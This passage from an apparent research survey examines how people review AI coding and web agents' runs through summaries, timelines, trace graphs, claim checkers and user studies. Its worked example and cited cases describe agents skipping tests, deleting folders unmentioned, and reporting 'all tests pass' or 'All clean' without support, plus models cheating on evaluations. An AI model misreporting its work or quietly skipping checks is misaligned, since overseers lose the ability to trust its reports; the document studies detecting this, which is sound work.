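| 31–45 | Finished the parser and cleaned up | 9 reads, 2 edits, 4 commands | Export test marked as skipped (31); day assumed to come first (38); cache folder deleted (44) |
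| 46–60 | Added two tests and ran the importer tests | 8 reads, 3 edits, 4 commands | 18 importer tests passed (52); no full run after the last edit (49) |

The third level is the log, which opens at the right step when the reviewer clicks a number.

The model's summary of steps 31 to 45 is accurate but covers none of the three decisive steps. An overview based only on the four summaries would describe an uneventful repair. The program's lines report the skipped test and the deletion, but a model has to flag the date assumption. If it doesn't, the reviewer may still open the phase because of the other two flags and find the assumption at step 38. If steps were grouped by file, step 38 would be in the parser group, which would have no warning.

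Reviewers can find some of what the flags miss by searching the log directly. *View-oriented Conversation Compiler for Agent Trace Analysis* (2026) turns a log into a folded overview, a searchable version and the full text. Each search result shows its content type and its line numbers in the full text, so a reader can skip the summaries. A reviewer who knows the company has an American office could search the log for "month" and find the edit at step 38 even if every summary had left it out.

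## Timelines and trace viewers

Unlike a summary, which shortens a run by leaving out steps, a timeline marks every step but leaves out most of what each step contains. Its omission rate, as defined earlier for agents' self-reports, would be a perfect 0. But the mark for step 38 of the date-bug run shows only that the agent edited a file, not which date format it assumed.

Researchers developed such displays for hospital records and website visits long before agents existed.

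### Drawing sequences of events

An agent's run is an event sequence, a list of separate events in time order, like a patient's treatments or a website visitor's clicks. *Survey on Visual Analysis of Event Sequence Data* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2020) compares 30 much-cited systems for drawing event sequences. The earliest is LifeLines (1996), which spread events along a time axis. LifeFlow (2011) merged many records into one tree, and EventFlow (2013) put such a tree beside the individual timelines. All 30 systems have filters, 18 draw timelines, eight merge sequences and seven align them.

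Time usually runs from left to right, and each type of event can have its own row, or lane. Some timelines give every event a mark of the same size, while others stretch the mark over the event's duration, as *Timeline-based Process Discovery* (2024) describes. Readers can filter out the event types or periods they don't need.

Alignment shifts several sequences sideways until a chosen event in each falls at the same position, so the reader can compare what came before and after it. *Evaluating Alignment Approaches in Superimposed Time-Series and Temporal Event-Sequence Visualizations* (2019) cites a case in which analysts aligned application logs on an error message to find what had preceded it. A reviewer could align an agent's past runs on the last edit. If 19 runs ended with the full test suite and one ended with only 18 tests, that run would stand out, provided the timeline's marks show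 the number of tests.

Tools can merge similar sequences and draw them as one, often with a width that shows how many were merged. They can also merge several events into one, but *Chronodes* (2016) warns that this hides information and makes the original data hard to recover.

Automatic summaries discard even more. CoreFlow, for example, builds a tree from many sequences as follows:

1. It ranks the events, for instance by how many sequences contain them, and adds the top one to the tree.
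2. It separates the sequences that contain this event from those that don't.
3. It cuts off the part of each sequence up to that event and repeats the procedure on both groups, until too few sequences remain.

In *A Comparative Evaluation of Visual Summarization Techniques for Event Sequences*, Zinat, Yang and colleagues (2023) set that minimum at 5% to 30% of all sequences. Even at 5%, a folder deletion that occurs in 3 of 100 runs would not appear.

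In one study, 180 people rated how well summaries from three algorithms conveyed known facts about six datasets. On a seven-point scale, the average ratings were 2.95 for CoreFlow, 3.35 for SentenTree and 3.86 for Sequence Synopsis, all below the midpoint. The most common complaint was that key events were missing. Sequence Synopsis drew the fewest of these complaints but took the longest to read. It groups similar sequences and looks for one pattern per group that needs few edits to reproduce the originals. A viewer for agent runs could show the reviewer those edits, which show where a run departed from the usual course.

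A more recent review, *Time Series Information Visualization* (2025), describes ViDX, a factory display that works similarly. It draws normal production cycles as a shaded band and highlights the abnormal ones. This approach suits a reviewer better than a summary of frequent patterns, but it requires a collection of comparable runs.

### How viewers display an agent's run

Many viewers rely on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. It records each operation as a span, with a start time, an end time and usually a parent, which is the operation that started it. Viewers draw spans as bars, with children below their parent, so a reader can see, for example, that one agent called another and how long the second agent took.

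OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers how to record agents' operations as spans. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, uses these conventions to draw one lane per agent. The calling agent has to record the handoff, and each agent needs its own name, or its spans appear as "Unknown". Under the conventions, a tool call is named after the tool, so if the agent in the date-bug run did everything through a command line, the deletion at step 44 and the tests at step 52 would have the same name. A reviewer could tell them apart only by opening them or by using a viewer that sorts commands by what they do.

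Other viewers start with text. A trace in Laminar, another monitoring tool, can have thousands of spans, but Laminar's *Viewing traces* says the viewer opens on a transcript of the input, the model's turns and the tool calls in reading order. Users can switch to a tree or a timeline. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has a viewer that lists past evaluations. Clicking a test case opens its messages, score and metadata, according to UK AISI's *Log Viewer*. In October 2026, UK AISI added a tab for recorded terminal sessions. Like the screenshots that Magentic-UI links to an agent's actions, these recordings show what was on the screen, regardless of what the agent wrote about it.

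*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool that lists the messages several agents exchange and includes an overview chart for long histories. A user can return to an earlier message, edit it and run the agents again from there. With a tool like this, a reviewer could rerun the date-bug task from just before step 38 and tell the agent that some files come from an American office.

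Graphs show how steps are connected. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) merges repeated actions into one node, joins the nodes in the order of execution and colors them by phase. Across 3,973 coding runs, the average log had 35,664 lines and the average graph about 35 nodes and 50 links. Loops are easy to see in such a graph. Fixed rules determine the colors, and a test can count as searching for the bug if it comes before an edit and as checking the fix if it comes after. Both test runs in the date-bug run came after the first edit, so both would probably count as checks.

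Graphs can also include options the agent didn't take, which don't fit on a timeline. In the runs that Suh and colleagues used to test Atlas, the agent postponed an average of 22 options per run and ruled out 6. A graph like this would show the assumption about dates in the date-bug run if the agent had recorded "month first" as a rejected option, but not if it never considered that alternative.

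A graph can show where something failed without showing whether the failure mattered. Yan and colleagues describe a VibeTrace user who had asked an agent to compare two interface techniques and present the result as a web page. The graph showed three failures. The first, a search that hit a usage limit, did no harm. The other two occurred because the agent had no tool for writing files, so it never produced the page. The user opened the failed steps and then learned this from the summary at the last node, so the diagnosis depended on text rather than the graph.

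### Searching across many runs

Docent, a tool from the research organization Transluce, helps users study many runs at once. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes one method, in which a model checks each run separately for a behavior, such as trying to open files that don't exist, and a second step groups the findings by cause. Transluce used to recommend a built-in search for this, but its *Search and clustering* now advises users to have a coding agent draw up the analysis. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also uses AI tools to read transcripts, and it found cases of models cheating on its tests, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

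These tools can help a team find out how often its agent skips tests. A reviewer deciding whether to accept a single run can use that rate to judge how suspicious to be, but not to find out what happened in that run. *MUSE* (2026) argues more broadly that most existing tools show low-level events and suit people who build agents better than other users.

### The date-bug run in lanes

*Agent ATO* (Kawamoto, Higo and Kula, 2026) draws a coding agent's run as a row of equal rectangles. Below it are four copies of the row, each coloring one type of action (finding files, reading, writing or execution) and leaving the rest gray. File deletions count as writing, so the deletion at step 44 would be in the same lane as nine edits. The version below gives deletions and tests their own lanes, and "Command" covers all other commands. The positions of these actions are invented.

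```
Step      1          11         21         31         41         51
Read      xx.xxx.xxx x.x..x.x.x .x..x.xx.. .x.xxxx.x. xxx......x x.x.xxx.xx
Edit      .......... ....x...x. .....x..x. x......x.. .....xx.x. ..........
Test      .......... .......... ..x....... .......... .......... .x........
Delete    .......... .......... .......... .......... ...x...... ..........
Command   ..x....... ...x..x... x..x.....x ..x......x ....x..x.. ...x...x..
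Network   ......x... .x........ .......... .......... .......... ..........
```

Most readers would first notice the single mark in the Delete lane. They would also see that the agent tested only twice and made seven of its nine edits after the first test run, neither of which is in its own report.

The end of the date-bug run looks better than it was because a test follows the last edit, a pattern Kawamoto and colleagues present as a sign of checking. They ran the same agent ten times on one bug and compared two attempts that took a similar approach to the repair. The agent kept testing after its edits in one attempt, but the lanes clearly show no tests after the edits in the other. The date-bug run resembles the first attempt, but its last test run covered only the 18 importer tests.

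The length of the marks could show this. Suppose the run took 20 minutes, including 4 minutes for the full suite and 10 seconds for the importer tests. On a chart 60 characters wide and drawn to scale by time, the first test run would fill 12 characters and the second half a character. The deletion, which takes a fraction of a second, would be almost invisible. Marks of equal length keep the deletion visible but make the two test runs look alike. Printing the number of tests, 215 and 18, on equal marks would show both the deletion and the difference between the test runs.

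The skipped test and the date assumption are both inside edits, so no choice of marks would reveal them. Giving each edited file its own lane might prompt a reviewer to open step 31, because it is the only edit to the export tests. Step 38 would stand out less, because it is the last of five edits to the parser, where a reviewer expects edits.

### Evidence from users

Two teams tested viewers of this type by having people answer questions about runs, as in the VibeTrace study described earlier. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) gave eight people two runs of a research agent, one in their own interface and one in the agent's standard dashboard. AgentGUI has a feed of the agent's actions, a clock-based timeline, a terminal view and a debugging view. Participants answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI, taking 90 seconds per question, and 80% with the dashboard, taking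 145 seconds. Both interfaces held the same categories of information, so the gain probably came from how AgentGUI presented it.

The speed advantage was clearest for questions about how the agent had spent its time (59 seconds faster) and what files it had produced (74 seconds faster). However, the quiz told participants where to look, so it measured how quickly people can look something up. A reviewer of the date-bug run would first have to think to ask about the date format.

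Jyu and colleagues had five people search 25 runs at a time for features such as a command repeated at least 20 times or a tool result longer than 20,000 characters. Participants got 21 of 25 answers right with the graph viewer and 2 of 25 with a command-line viewer. They always used the command-line viewer first, so they had more practice by the time they used the graph viewer. A short script could also find most of the features. The researchers acknowledge that the order was fixed and that the tasks may favor visual search.

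*TraceView* (2026) presents a tool for labeling the relations between an agent's steps and drawing them as a graph. In a survey, five researchers found the tool useful for scanning runs but wanted graphs that were easier to read and navigate. Kawamoto and colleagues have not yet tested their lanes with users.

### Choosing between text, timeline and graph

The table matches displays to questions a reviewer might ask, with the basis for each choice.

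| Reviewer's question | Display | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the time go? | Timeline by clock | User test with 8 people (AgentGUI), who also had three other views |
| Which step failed, and what came before and after it? | Graph | User test with 20 people (VibeTrace) |
| Did the agent go in circles? | Graph that merges repeated actions | User test with 5 people (Graphectory Viewer), on tasks that favor it |
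| Did a full check follow the last edit? | Lanes in step order, with the number of tests | Two compared runs (Agent ATO), without users; the test count is design judgment |
| Did the agent delete or send anything? | Lanes in step order, with separate lanes for these actions | Design judgment |
| Is the decision inside an edit right? | Text of the edit and the agent's commentary | Design judgment |
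| Does this agent often do this? | Search across runs | Makers' documentation |

The three user tests had 33 participants in total. Each compared a new tool with a plainer one, but none compared a timeline with a graph. None asked participants to accept or reject a run, so even for the tested tools, the evidence about reviewers is only indirect.

Some evidence suggests that people use these displays to find the relevant text. Yan and colleagues watched eight experienced users of coding agents work with VibeTrace. They typically started in the conversation, used the overview to locate the part they needed and then inspected the details. Six spent most of their time in the graph panel, and the other two spent more than half of theirs in the conversation.

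The date-bug run has only nine edits. A reviewer who filters the lanes for edits and reads all nine in full will come across both the skipped test and the date assumption. They still have to recognize the assumption. A run with 200 edits would need a narrower filter.

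## Checking a report's claims against the log

A reviewer can also start from the report and look in the log for the evidence behind each claim. A typical report has only a few claims, so this takes much less reading than going through every edit.

### The procedure

1. Split the report into claims that can each be true or false on their own. "I changed the parser and all tests pass" contains two.
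2. Label each claim as an action (something the agent did), a non-action (something it left alone) or an outcome (a result).
3. Find every step in the log that bears on the claim.
4. Judge the evidence for support, scope and state. Support means that the results of those steps show what the agent claims. Scope means that they cover everything in the claim, such as all the tests or all the files. State means that they come from the version the reviewer is about to accept.

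The verdict is that the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, covers only part of it, or cannot settle it.

The type of claim determines where to look in the log. For a claimed action, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's program finds the first step that mentions the file or command named in the claim. That step may be a read from before the agent changed anything, so a careful check also includes later steps. A claim that the agent didn't do something, such as "I did not modify the config," holds if no step touches the config file. Checking this requires the complete log, and even then a script can change a file that its command line doesn't name.

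Claims about outcomes are harder to check because the step that made a change does not show that the change worked. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes an agent repairing a database with missing tables. The agent added calls to a routine that creates tables and told the user that this ensured the tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the routine discarded every instruction that began with a comment, and all the instructions did. The agent had made the edits, but nobody had tested them before the restart.

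An outcome claim needs a verifying step, a step that could have shown the outcome to be false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found reports that made outcome claims without one. In one session, the agent wrote "All tests pass", but its only commands were text searches through the test files. They suggest that an interface could mark outcome claims that have no verifying step.

Even when an agent has run a check, the output has to support the claim. An agent in the SWE-chat data ran a linter, a program that looks for errors and untidy code, and kept only the line of output listing 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent reported "All clean", but that line showed only that the linter had run. A later check found a formatting error.

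The state check matters because agents keep editing after they test. It also catches a fix that is in the wrong version. One agent told a user that its fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix. Programs can do much of this check by comparing versions. *Assay* (2026) describes a signed record of claims about code, in which a claim becomes stale when the code behind it changes. The agent cannot forge entries if a separate process holds the signing key. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a research assistant, labels each file as current, stale or unverified and flags citations that are older than the file's latest version.

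### The four claims in the date-bug run

Suppose the agent had run the old parser on two dates at step 14, and the parser read 13/04 with the day first but 03/04 with the month first.

| Claim | Type | Relevant steps | Support | Scope | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the cause | Outcome | Trial of the old parser (14) | Yes | Yes | Yes, the claim is about the old code |
| Changed the parser | Action | Edits (15, 19, 26, 29, 38) | Yes | Yes | Yes, no later edit undoes them |
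| Added two tests | Action | Edits (46, 47, 49) | Yes | Yes | Yes, no later edit removes them |
| All tests pass | Outcome | Test runs (23, 52), skipped test (31) | Only for the importer tests | No, 18 of more than 200 tests | Step 52 is current, but seven edits came after step 23 |

The last claim fails on scope. It could still be true, so the right verdict is that the evidence covers only part of it.

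Running the full suite now would not verify the claim, because the skip at step 31 could let the suite finish without a failure even though the export test never ran. A checker also has to compare the number of skipped tests with the number before the agent's first edit.

The first three claims pass, but the reviewer still does not know that the parser now assumes the day comes first. The claim about the parser is true but leaves out this assumption, and the procedure tests only what the agent wrote.

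### How well automatic checkers do

A person can check four claims in a few minutes, but a team that receives hundreds of reports will want a program to do it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge claims that their rules could not settle, and tested it by having a person judge 99 of those claims without seeing the model's verdicts. The model found support for 67% of the claims and the person for 36%. They agreed on 55 claims, which is little better than chance (Cohen's kappa 0.185). In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the person rejected. If the person's verdicts are taken as correct, the model caught only 41% of the unsupported claims.

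FaithDetector, the checker built for *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, did much better. It uses GPT-6 Astra, which reads the report and the log up to that point, picks out the claims, and gives each a verdict with evidence and reasons. The model is instructed to look for the kinds of error the researchers had found in real sessions, such as results from the wrong version. The baseline was the same model with the same material and the question "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

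Both methods faced the same 2,356 claims, about 484 of them unfaithful.

| | Plain request | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found (recall) | 59.71% (289 of 484) | 86.98% (421 of 484) |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful (precision) | 78.75% (289 of 367) | 90.93% (421 of 463) |

In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page, but the code loaded them only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector caught the mismatch, and the plain request did not. FaithDetector also wrongly flagged a claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because no step confirmed that the file existed. The human annotators accepted the claim, since the command normally creates that file.

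The comparison does not show which part of FaithDetector helped. Its instructions list types of error and make the model go through the claims one at a time, while the plain request lets the model stop after finding a few problems.

It would also be wrong to conclude that FaithDetector is twice as good as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's model because it found 87% of bad claims instead of 41%. The two tests differ in almost every respect:

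| | Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's model | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model | GPT-6 Astra, a flagship model |
| Instructions | Match a given claim to a list of candidate steps and judge whether they support it | Find the claims, look for known types of error and cite evidence |
| Claims in the test | 99 that fixed rules could not settle, chosen to cover the model's different verdicts | All claims in a random sample of reports, except those the annotators could not settle |
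| Human standard | A forced choice: does a step in the log support the claim? | Unfaithful only if the evidence contradicts the claim or the claim clearly goes beyond it |
| Share of bad claims | 64% | 21% |

The standard people use to judge claims may matter as much as the model. Suppose an agent writes that a fix works but never tests it. Under the forced choice, the claim is probably unsupported, because no step shows the fix working. In the FaithDetector study, a missing test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful. A checker that judges such claims correctly under one standard will therefore get them wrong under the other.

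FaithDetector's results probably look better than they would in daily use. The annotators set aside claims they could not settle from the surviving records, but a reviewer still has to decide about those. The researchers acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector. Precision also depends on how common unfaithful claims are. If only one claim in twenty were unfaithful and the error rates stayed the same, a third of its alarms would be false.

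A checker can also give bad reasons for a correct verdict. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, gave two models records of software checks, some of them incomplete, and asked for the facts, a verdict and the verdict's scope. In 128 attempts, the models gave 122 verdicts, all correct. But 16 of those answers misstated the facts, and another 11 claimed more than the check had covered. A reviewer who repeats the checker's explanation could spread a mistake that doesn't show up in the checker's accuracy score.

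### Whether the agent really checked

Some tools ignore the report's claims and use fixed rules, called behavioral detectors, to label what an agent did in a run. If a label such as "verified its result" were reliable, it would be a quick way to confirm a claim like "I double-checked the figures".

*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) audited detectors of this type. Agents solved school arithmetic problems with a calculator that returned a wrong result in 15% of calls. The detector recorded a verification whenever the agent repeated a calculation from an earlier step. One of the researchers then read 81 of the runs and judged whether the agent had verified anything.

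The detector's labels matched the researcher's on 67 of the 81 runs (83%), but kappa was only 0.29. The researcher had found verification in just 6 runs, so a detector that never reported any would have matched on 75. Of the 16 runs that the detector labeled as verified, only 4 were. In many of the others, the agent was stuck in a loop, repeating the same call. The detector also missed two runs in which the agent explained why a result was wrong without recalculating it.

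The researcher had chosen the runs and could see the automatic labels, which should have raised agreement. Two other people labeled 40 randomly chosen runs without seeing any labels, and they agreed with each other no better (kappa 0.29). "Verified" is therefore hard for people to judge too, and some of the automatic checkers' apparent errors may be disagreements about what counts as checking.

The detector also cannot recognize a silent correction, in which the agent receives a wrong number and continues with the right one without repeating the call. This was common in arithmetic, where a model can often work out the answer itself. In a chemistry task, the models had to look up molecular energies they could not recalculate. They used the wrong value in 681 of 702 cases and repeated only 2 of 718 faulty lookups, so a reviewer cannot infer that an agent checks hard results because it checks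 easy ones.

Adeniji and colleagues recommend that each label include its evidence and note whether the question applied to the run and whether a limit cut the run short. In the date-bug run, the label "tests run after the last edit: yes" would be accurate but misleading. With its evidence, it would read "yes, 18 importer tests at step 52".

### When a passed check proves too little

A check can run after the last edit, cover the right feature and pass without showing that the claim is true. Gao traces an example in Django, which wraps the output of its commands in an object with a flush function. Calling flush should make any waiting text appear immediately, but it did nothing. The project's test for the repair writes some text, calls flush, writes again, and checks whether the underlying output was flushed at any point.

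An agent running Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, made every write flush automatically but left the flush function broken. The test passed because of the automatic flushes, and the agent reported that it had fixed the bug. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the call to the flush function, the repair failed. The repair also introduced a new error for outputs that can be written to but have no flush function.

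Programmers often confirm that a test fails on the old code and passes on the new code. That check would not have helped here, because the test did both, and it gave the same results for a correct repair by another model, Devstral. The test could distinguish the broken code from the repaired code, but it could not show which operation had produced the flush.

A check may also not run at all. In another of Gao's cases, a helper script could print that all tests were clean even though npm, the program that should have run them, was missing. Gao counts a check that crashes before reaching the test as unknown, not failed, and a claim checker should do the same. These cases show how a passed check can mislead, but not how often, because Gao chose tasks likely to have this problem.

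The two tests the agent added in the date-bug run may have a similar weakness. If one of them checks that 03/04/2026 is imported as 3 April, it will pass, because the agent wrote the parser and the test from the same assumption. A checker will correctly find that the agent added two tests and that they pass, but the reviewer will still have no evidence that the company's files put the day first.

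### Linking claims to evidence

The slow part of checking is finding the relevant steps, so several systems store the links in advance. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, present a tool that runs alongside a coding agent and turns its log into a graph. It has three layers:

- Trace records are the messages, tool calls and results, which a program copies from the log.
- Evidence nodes each combine a few related records, such as a command and its output, or represent a file, table or plot.
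- Workflow nodes group the evidence nodes into phases, such as inspecting, executing or validating, and also hold the agent's claims.

Labeled links connect the nodes. For example, a test run "supports" a claim, and a changed file is "checked by" a test. The reviewer selects a claim, follows its links back and opens the records behind them.

In one demonstration, an agent added a path-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library for graphs. Its first version passed the tests. The agent then looked up how the library handles missing nodes, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. Its final message mentioned only one passing run. The graph of the agent's work showed the two test runs separately, so a reviewer could see which test covered which behavior.

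A program produces the records, but a language model groups them and draws the links. It could link step 52 of the date-bug run to "all tests pass" with the label "supports", and a reviewer might take the link as proof. Kim and colleagues warn that the graph can be incomplete or wrong, and their interface keeps the original records available. They demonstrated it on two sessions but did not test it with reviewers.

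The agent could instead write the link together with the claim. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, trained a small model to do this when it answers questions about images with the help of tools. For each sentence, the model names the tool call it relied on, the piece of evidence, and the relation between the two: quotation, compression (a faithful shortening) or inference. A verifier gives each record

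*v* = *v*(call) × *v*(source) × *v*(relation)

Each factor is 1 or 0, and the three factors are whether the call exists, whether the evidence is authentic and whether the relation holds. In the final stage of training, the model earned a reward only if its answer was correct and every record scored 1. The share of its records that passed, which the researchers used to measure traceability, rose from 77.53% to 93.61%.

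For "all tests pass", the agent would cite step 52, the output "18 passed" and the relation "inference". The step exists and the output is authentic, so the first two factors are 1. The claim fails only on the third factor, the one that requires judgment. Records like these save the reviewer a search, but the reviewer still has to do the scope check.

Numerical claims are easier to check. *NumTrace* (2026) uses fixed rules to audit reports by financial agents. The rules extract every number and record its source, how the agent calculated it, and what it refers to, including the period, unit and scope. Agents could report test results with the same fields. Having to fill in "scope: 18 importer tests" would make it harder for an agent to write that all tests pass. But *NumTrace* scores the numbers against reference answers, which a reviewer of real work does not have.

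Yu and colleagues also tested for citations that add nothing while preparing their training data. They removed each cited piece of evidence, had a model answer again, and discarded the example if the answer and its records stayed the same. A harness could try this on a report by hiding the cited step from the checker. If the checker still accepts the claim, its acceptance did not depend on that step.

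### From the log back to the report

All of these methods start from claims, so they cannot find a consequential step that the agent never mentioned.

Using only a claim checker could make reports worse, because an agent can avoid false claims by claiming less. For example, deleting the sentence about the tests would make the date-bug report perfectly precise. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* suggests a test in which evaluators score an overstated report, a faithful one and an overcautious one about the same work. The three should get the same credit for the task but different scores for reporting. The researchers have not run this test.

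The remedy is a second pass in the opposite direction, from the log to the report:

1. A program removes the steps that only read something and lists the rest.
2. For each remaining step, a checker looks for a claim that covers it. A claim covers a step only if someone who reads it would learn what the reviewer needs to know about that step.
3. For each uncovered step, the checker asks whether knowing about it could change the decision. The selection rules described earlier, such as naming every irreversible action and every skipped check, can settle many of these cases without a model.
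4. The checker compares the request, the plan and the project's rules with the log to find work that the agent never did.
5. The harness adds whatever remains to the report, with step numbers.

In the date-bug run, removing the 34 reads leaves 26 steps. The claim about the parser covers five edits, the claim about new tests covers three, and the claim that all tests pass at least refers to step 52. Of the remaining 17 steps, 12 are routine commands, which a program can mostly recognize by name. The other five are the two downloads, the full test run with its three failures, the skipped test and the deleted folder. The fourth item on the list adds the full test run that the agent planned for the end but never did.

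Step 38 is not among the five, because the agent did report that it changed the parser. The second item catches this step only if the checker compares the content of the edit with the claim. For every edit, the checker should identify which choices the request left open and whether the report mentions them.

The simplest version of this pass covers only irreversible commands, and it would add very little text to a report. The irreversible commands that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted make up 0.3% of all steps, or about one for every five sessions. Their search would have caught the deleted folder if the agent used an ordinary recursive delete.

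Nobody appears to have measured how well the full pass works on agent logs. The nearest evidence is the medical test by Fox and colleagues, in which a similar fact-by-fact check missed about three quarters of the omissions. A program can do more with an agent's log, because it can list the edits, deletions and test runs without a model. A model still has to judge whether a claim covers a step, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's model was too lenient in that judgment. A lenient checker would count "I changed the parser" as covering step 38.

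## Whether reviewers catch mistakes from summaries

A checker can flag claims that a log doesn't support, but a person still has to decide whether to accept the run. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues have examined that decision most closely, in three studies with Magentic-UI, a web-agent interface that lists an agent's actions under the steps of its plan. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were already familiar with AI agents.

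### Reviewing with the standard interface

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, so they had to return to work they had not watched. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again. They had a description of every action, a summary of each group of actions, screenshots, and a closing summary with the answer to help them check the work. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

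| Task | Completed attempts | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a certain restaurant in the cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site to a file | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family saves with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium | 12 | 10 |

16 of 31 attempts ended with a wrong result. This is the error rate of the person and the agent together. We can't tell what share of mistakes people missed, because the researchers do not report how often the agent was wrong before anyone stepped in.

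In the one wrong pizza order, the participant had also asked for two side dishes. The agent reported three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. On the recipe task, the agent usually failed because it did not scroll down to the appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible.

In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The day-first assumption in the date-bug run is the same kind of mistake. The request left a choice open, the agent made it, and the result looked normal.

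Some participants noticed a problem but accepted the result. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. Another got five of the six recipes and considered that good enough, which may have been reasonable. The researchers also judged leniently, counting the agent's default choices as correct unless the participant had asked for something else.

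### Three shorter displays

In the second study, the researchers replaced the long list of actions with three kinds of handmade summary. Participants judged whether the answers from finished runs were correct, and could also choose "insufficient information."

- The flowchart showed the main actions as boxes in order.
- The cited text described the answer and how the agent had reached it, with underlined phrases that opened the matching screenshots.
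- The specification was a checklist of requirements that the answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum membership did not need to cover guests.

Each display had its own three tasks, two with a wrong answer and one with a right answer. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
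|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 390 s |
| Cited text | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 s |

The ranking is uncertain because only six verdicts separate the best display from the worst on wrong answers, and the flowchart may have had harder tasks. Participants also spent over two minutes longer per task with the specification. They went back to the original list of actions eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited text. Some of the specification's advantage may therefore come from the extra time and reading of the log.

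Participants ranked the full Magentic-UI interface last on average when asked which display they preferred. But the eight who also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put it first because of its detail.

### "Reasonable" steps and wrong answers

Half of the participants in the second study justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the agent's process was reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Others pointed to the presence of evidence, including one who had accepted a wrong answer with a screenshot for every criterion they could think of.

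Judging the process is sensible, and participants also used it to find errors. One rejected an answer after seeing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required. But an odd-looking process is much stronger evidence that an answer is wrong than a reasonable-looking one is that it's right. Suppose half of all answers are wrong, and the process looks reasonable for 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. An odd-looking process then lowers the chance that the answer is right from 50% to 20%, but a reasonable-looking one raises it only to 54%.

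Agents are good at producing a reasonable process, because making a sensible plan is easier than carrying it out correctly. A flowchart of the date-bug run would look like good engineering, because the agent's errors were in the content of the steps.

The researchers also copied the agent's own account into the displays, marking a requirement as met if it was recorded as met in the log, even when it wasn't. This was realistic, because a model that writes summaries from an agent's commentary could easily do the same, but it meant that some participants saw a checklist with a false check mark.

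### Faster and more confident

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the Magentic-UI log view. A green check, a yellow question mark or a red cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement, and clicking the mark opened the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four finished runs with this interface and four with a copy of the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per run.

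They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface (77.1%) and 35 of 48 with the old one (72.9%). Hedges' *g*, the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, was 0.18. The 95% interval ran from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new interface could have improved their accuracy or reduced it.

The published averages imply that participants caught no more mistakes with the new interface than with the old one. With each interface, they recognized 13 of the 24 wrong answers and accepted the other 11. The two additional correct judgments both came from right answers, which participants wrongly rejected twice with the old interface and never with the new one.

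Reviewers worked faster when they caught a mistake, averaging 230 seconds instead of 271, although the interval for this difference includes zero. Their confidence, rated on a scale from 1 to 7, changed more.

| Participant's verdict | Average confidence, old interface | Average confidence, new interface |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
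| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

Confidence rose most when participants accepted a wrong answer (*g* = 0.85), but the size of the effect is very uncertain because the interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88 and rests on 11 judgments per interface. If the effect is real, the new interface removes a way to catch mistakes. With the old interface, participants were clearly less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a team could have sent the doubtful acceptances to a second reviewer. That difference disappeared with the new interface.

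The researchers suspect that the rows of green check marks contributed. One participant explained their acceptance by saying that the plan, requirements and assumptions all made sense to them, which is the "reasonable process" argument applied to a checklist.

Participants accepted 35 answers with the new interface, and 11 of them (31%) were wrong. That share depends on how many of the answers were wrong to begin with, which the researchers set at half. If 10% had been wrong and participants had judged equally well, about 5% of the accepted answers would have been wrong, compared with 10% without review.

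### Evidence pages for web agents

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), an independent team, got similar results with a different kind of help. They gave 14 people at a research university an agent's answers to eight web tasks, such as finding the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had to submit the correct answer, which is harder than judging whether the agent's was right.

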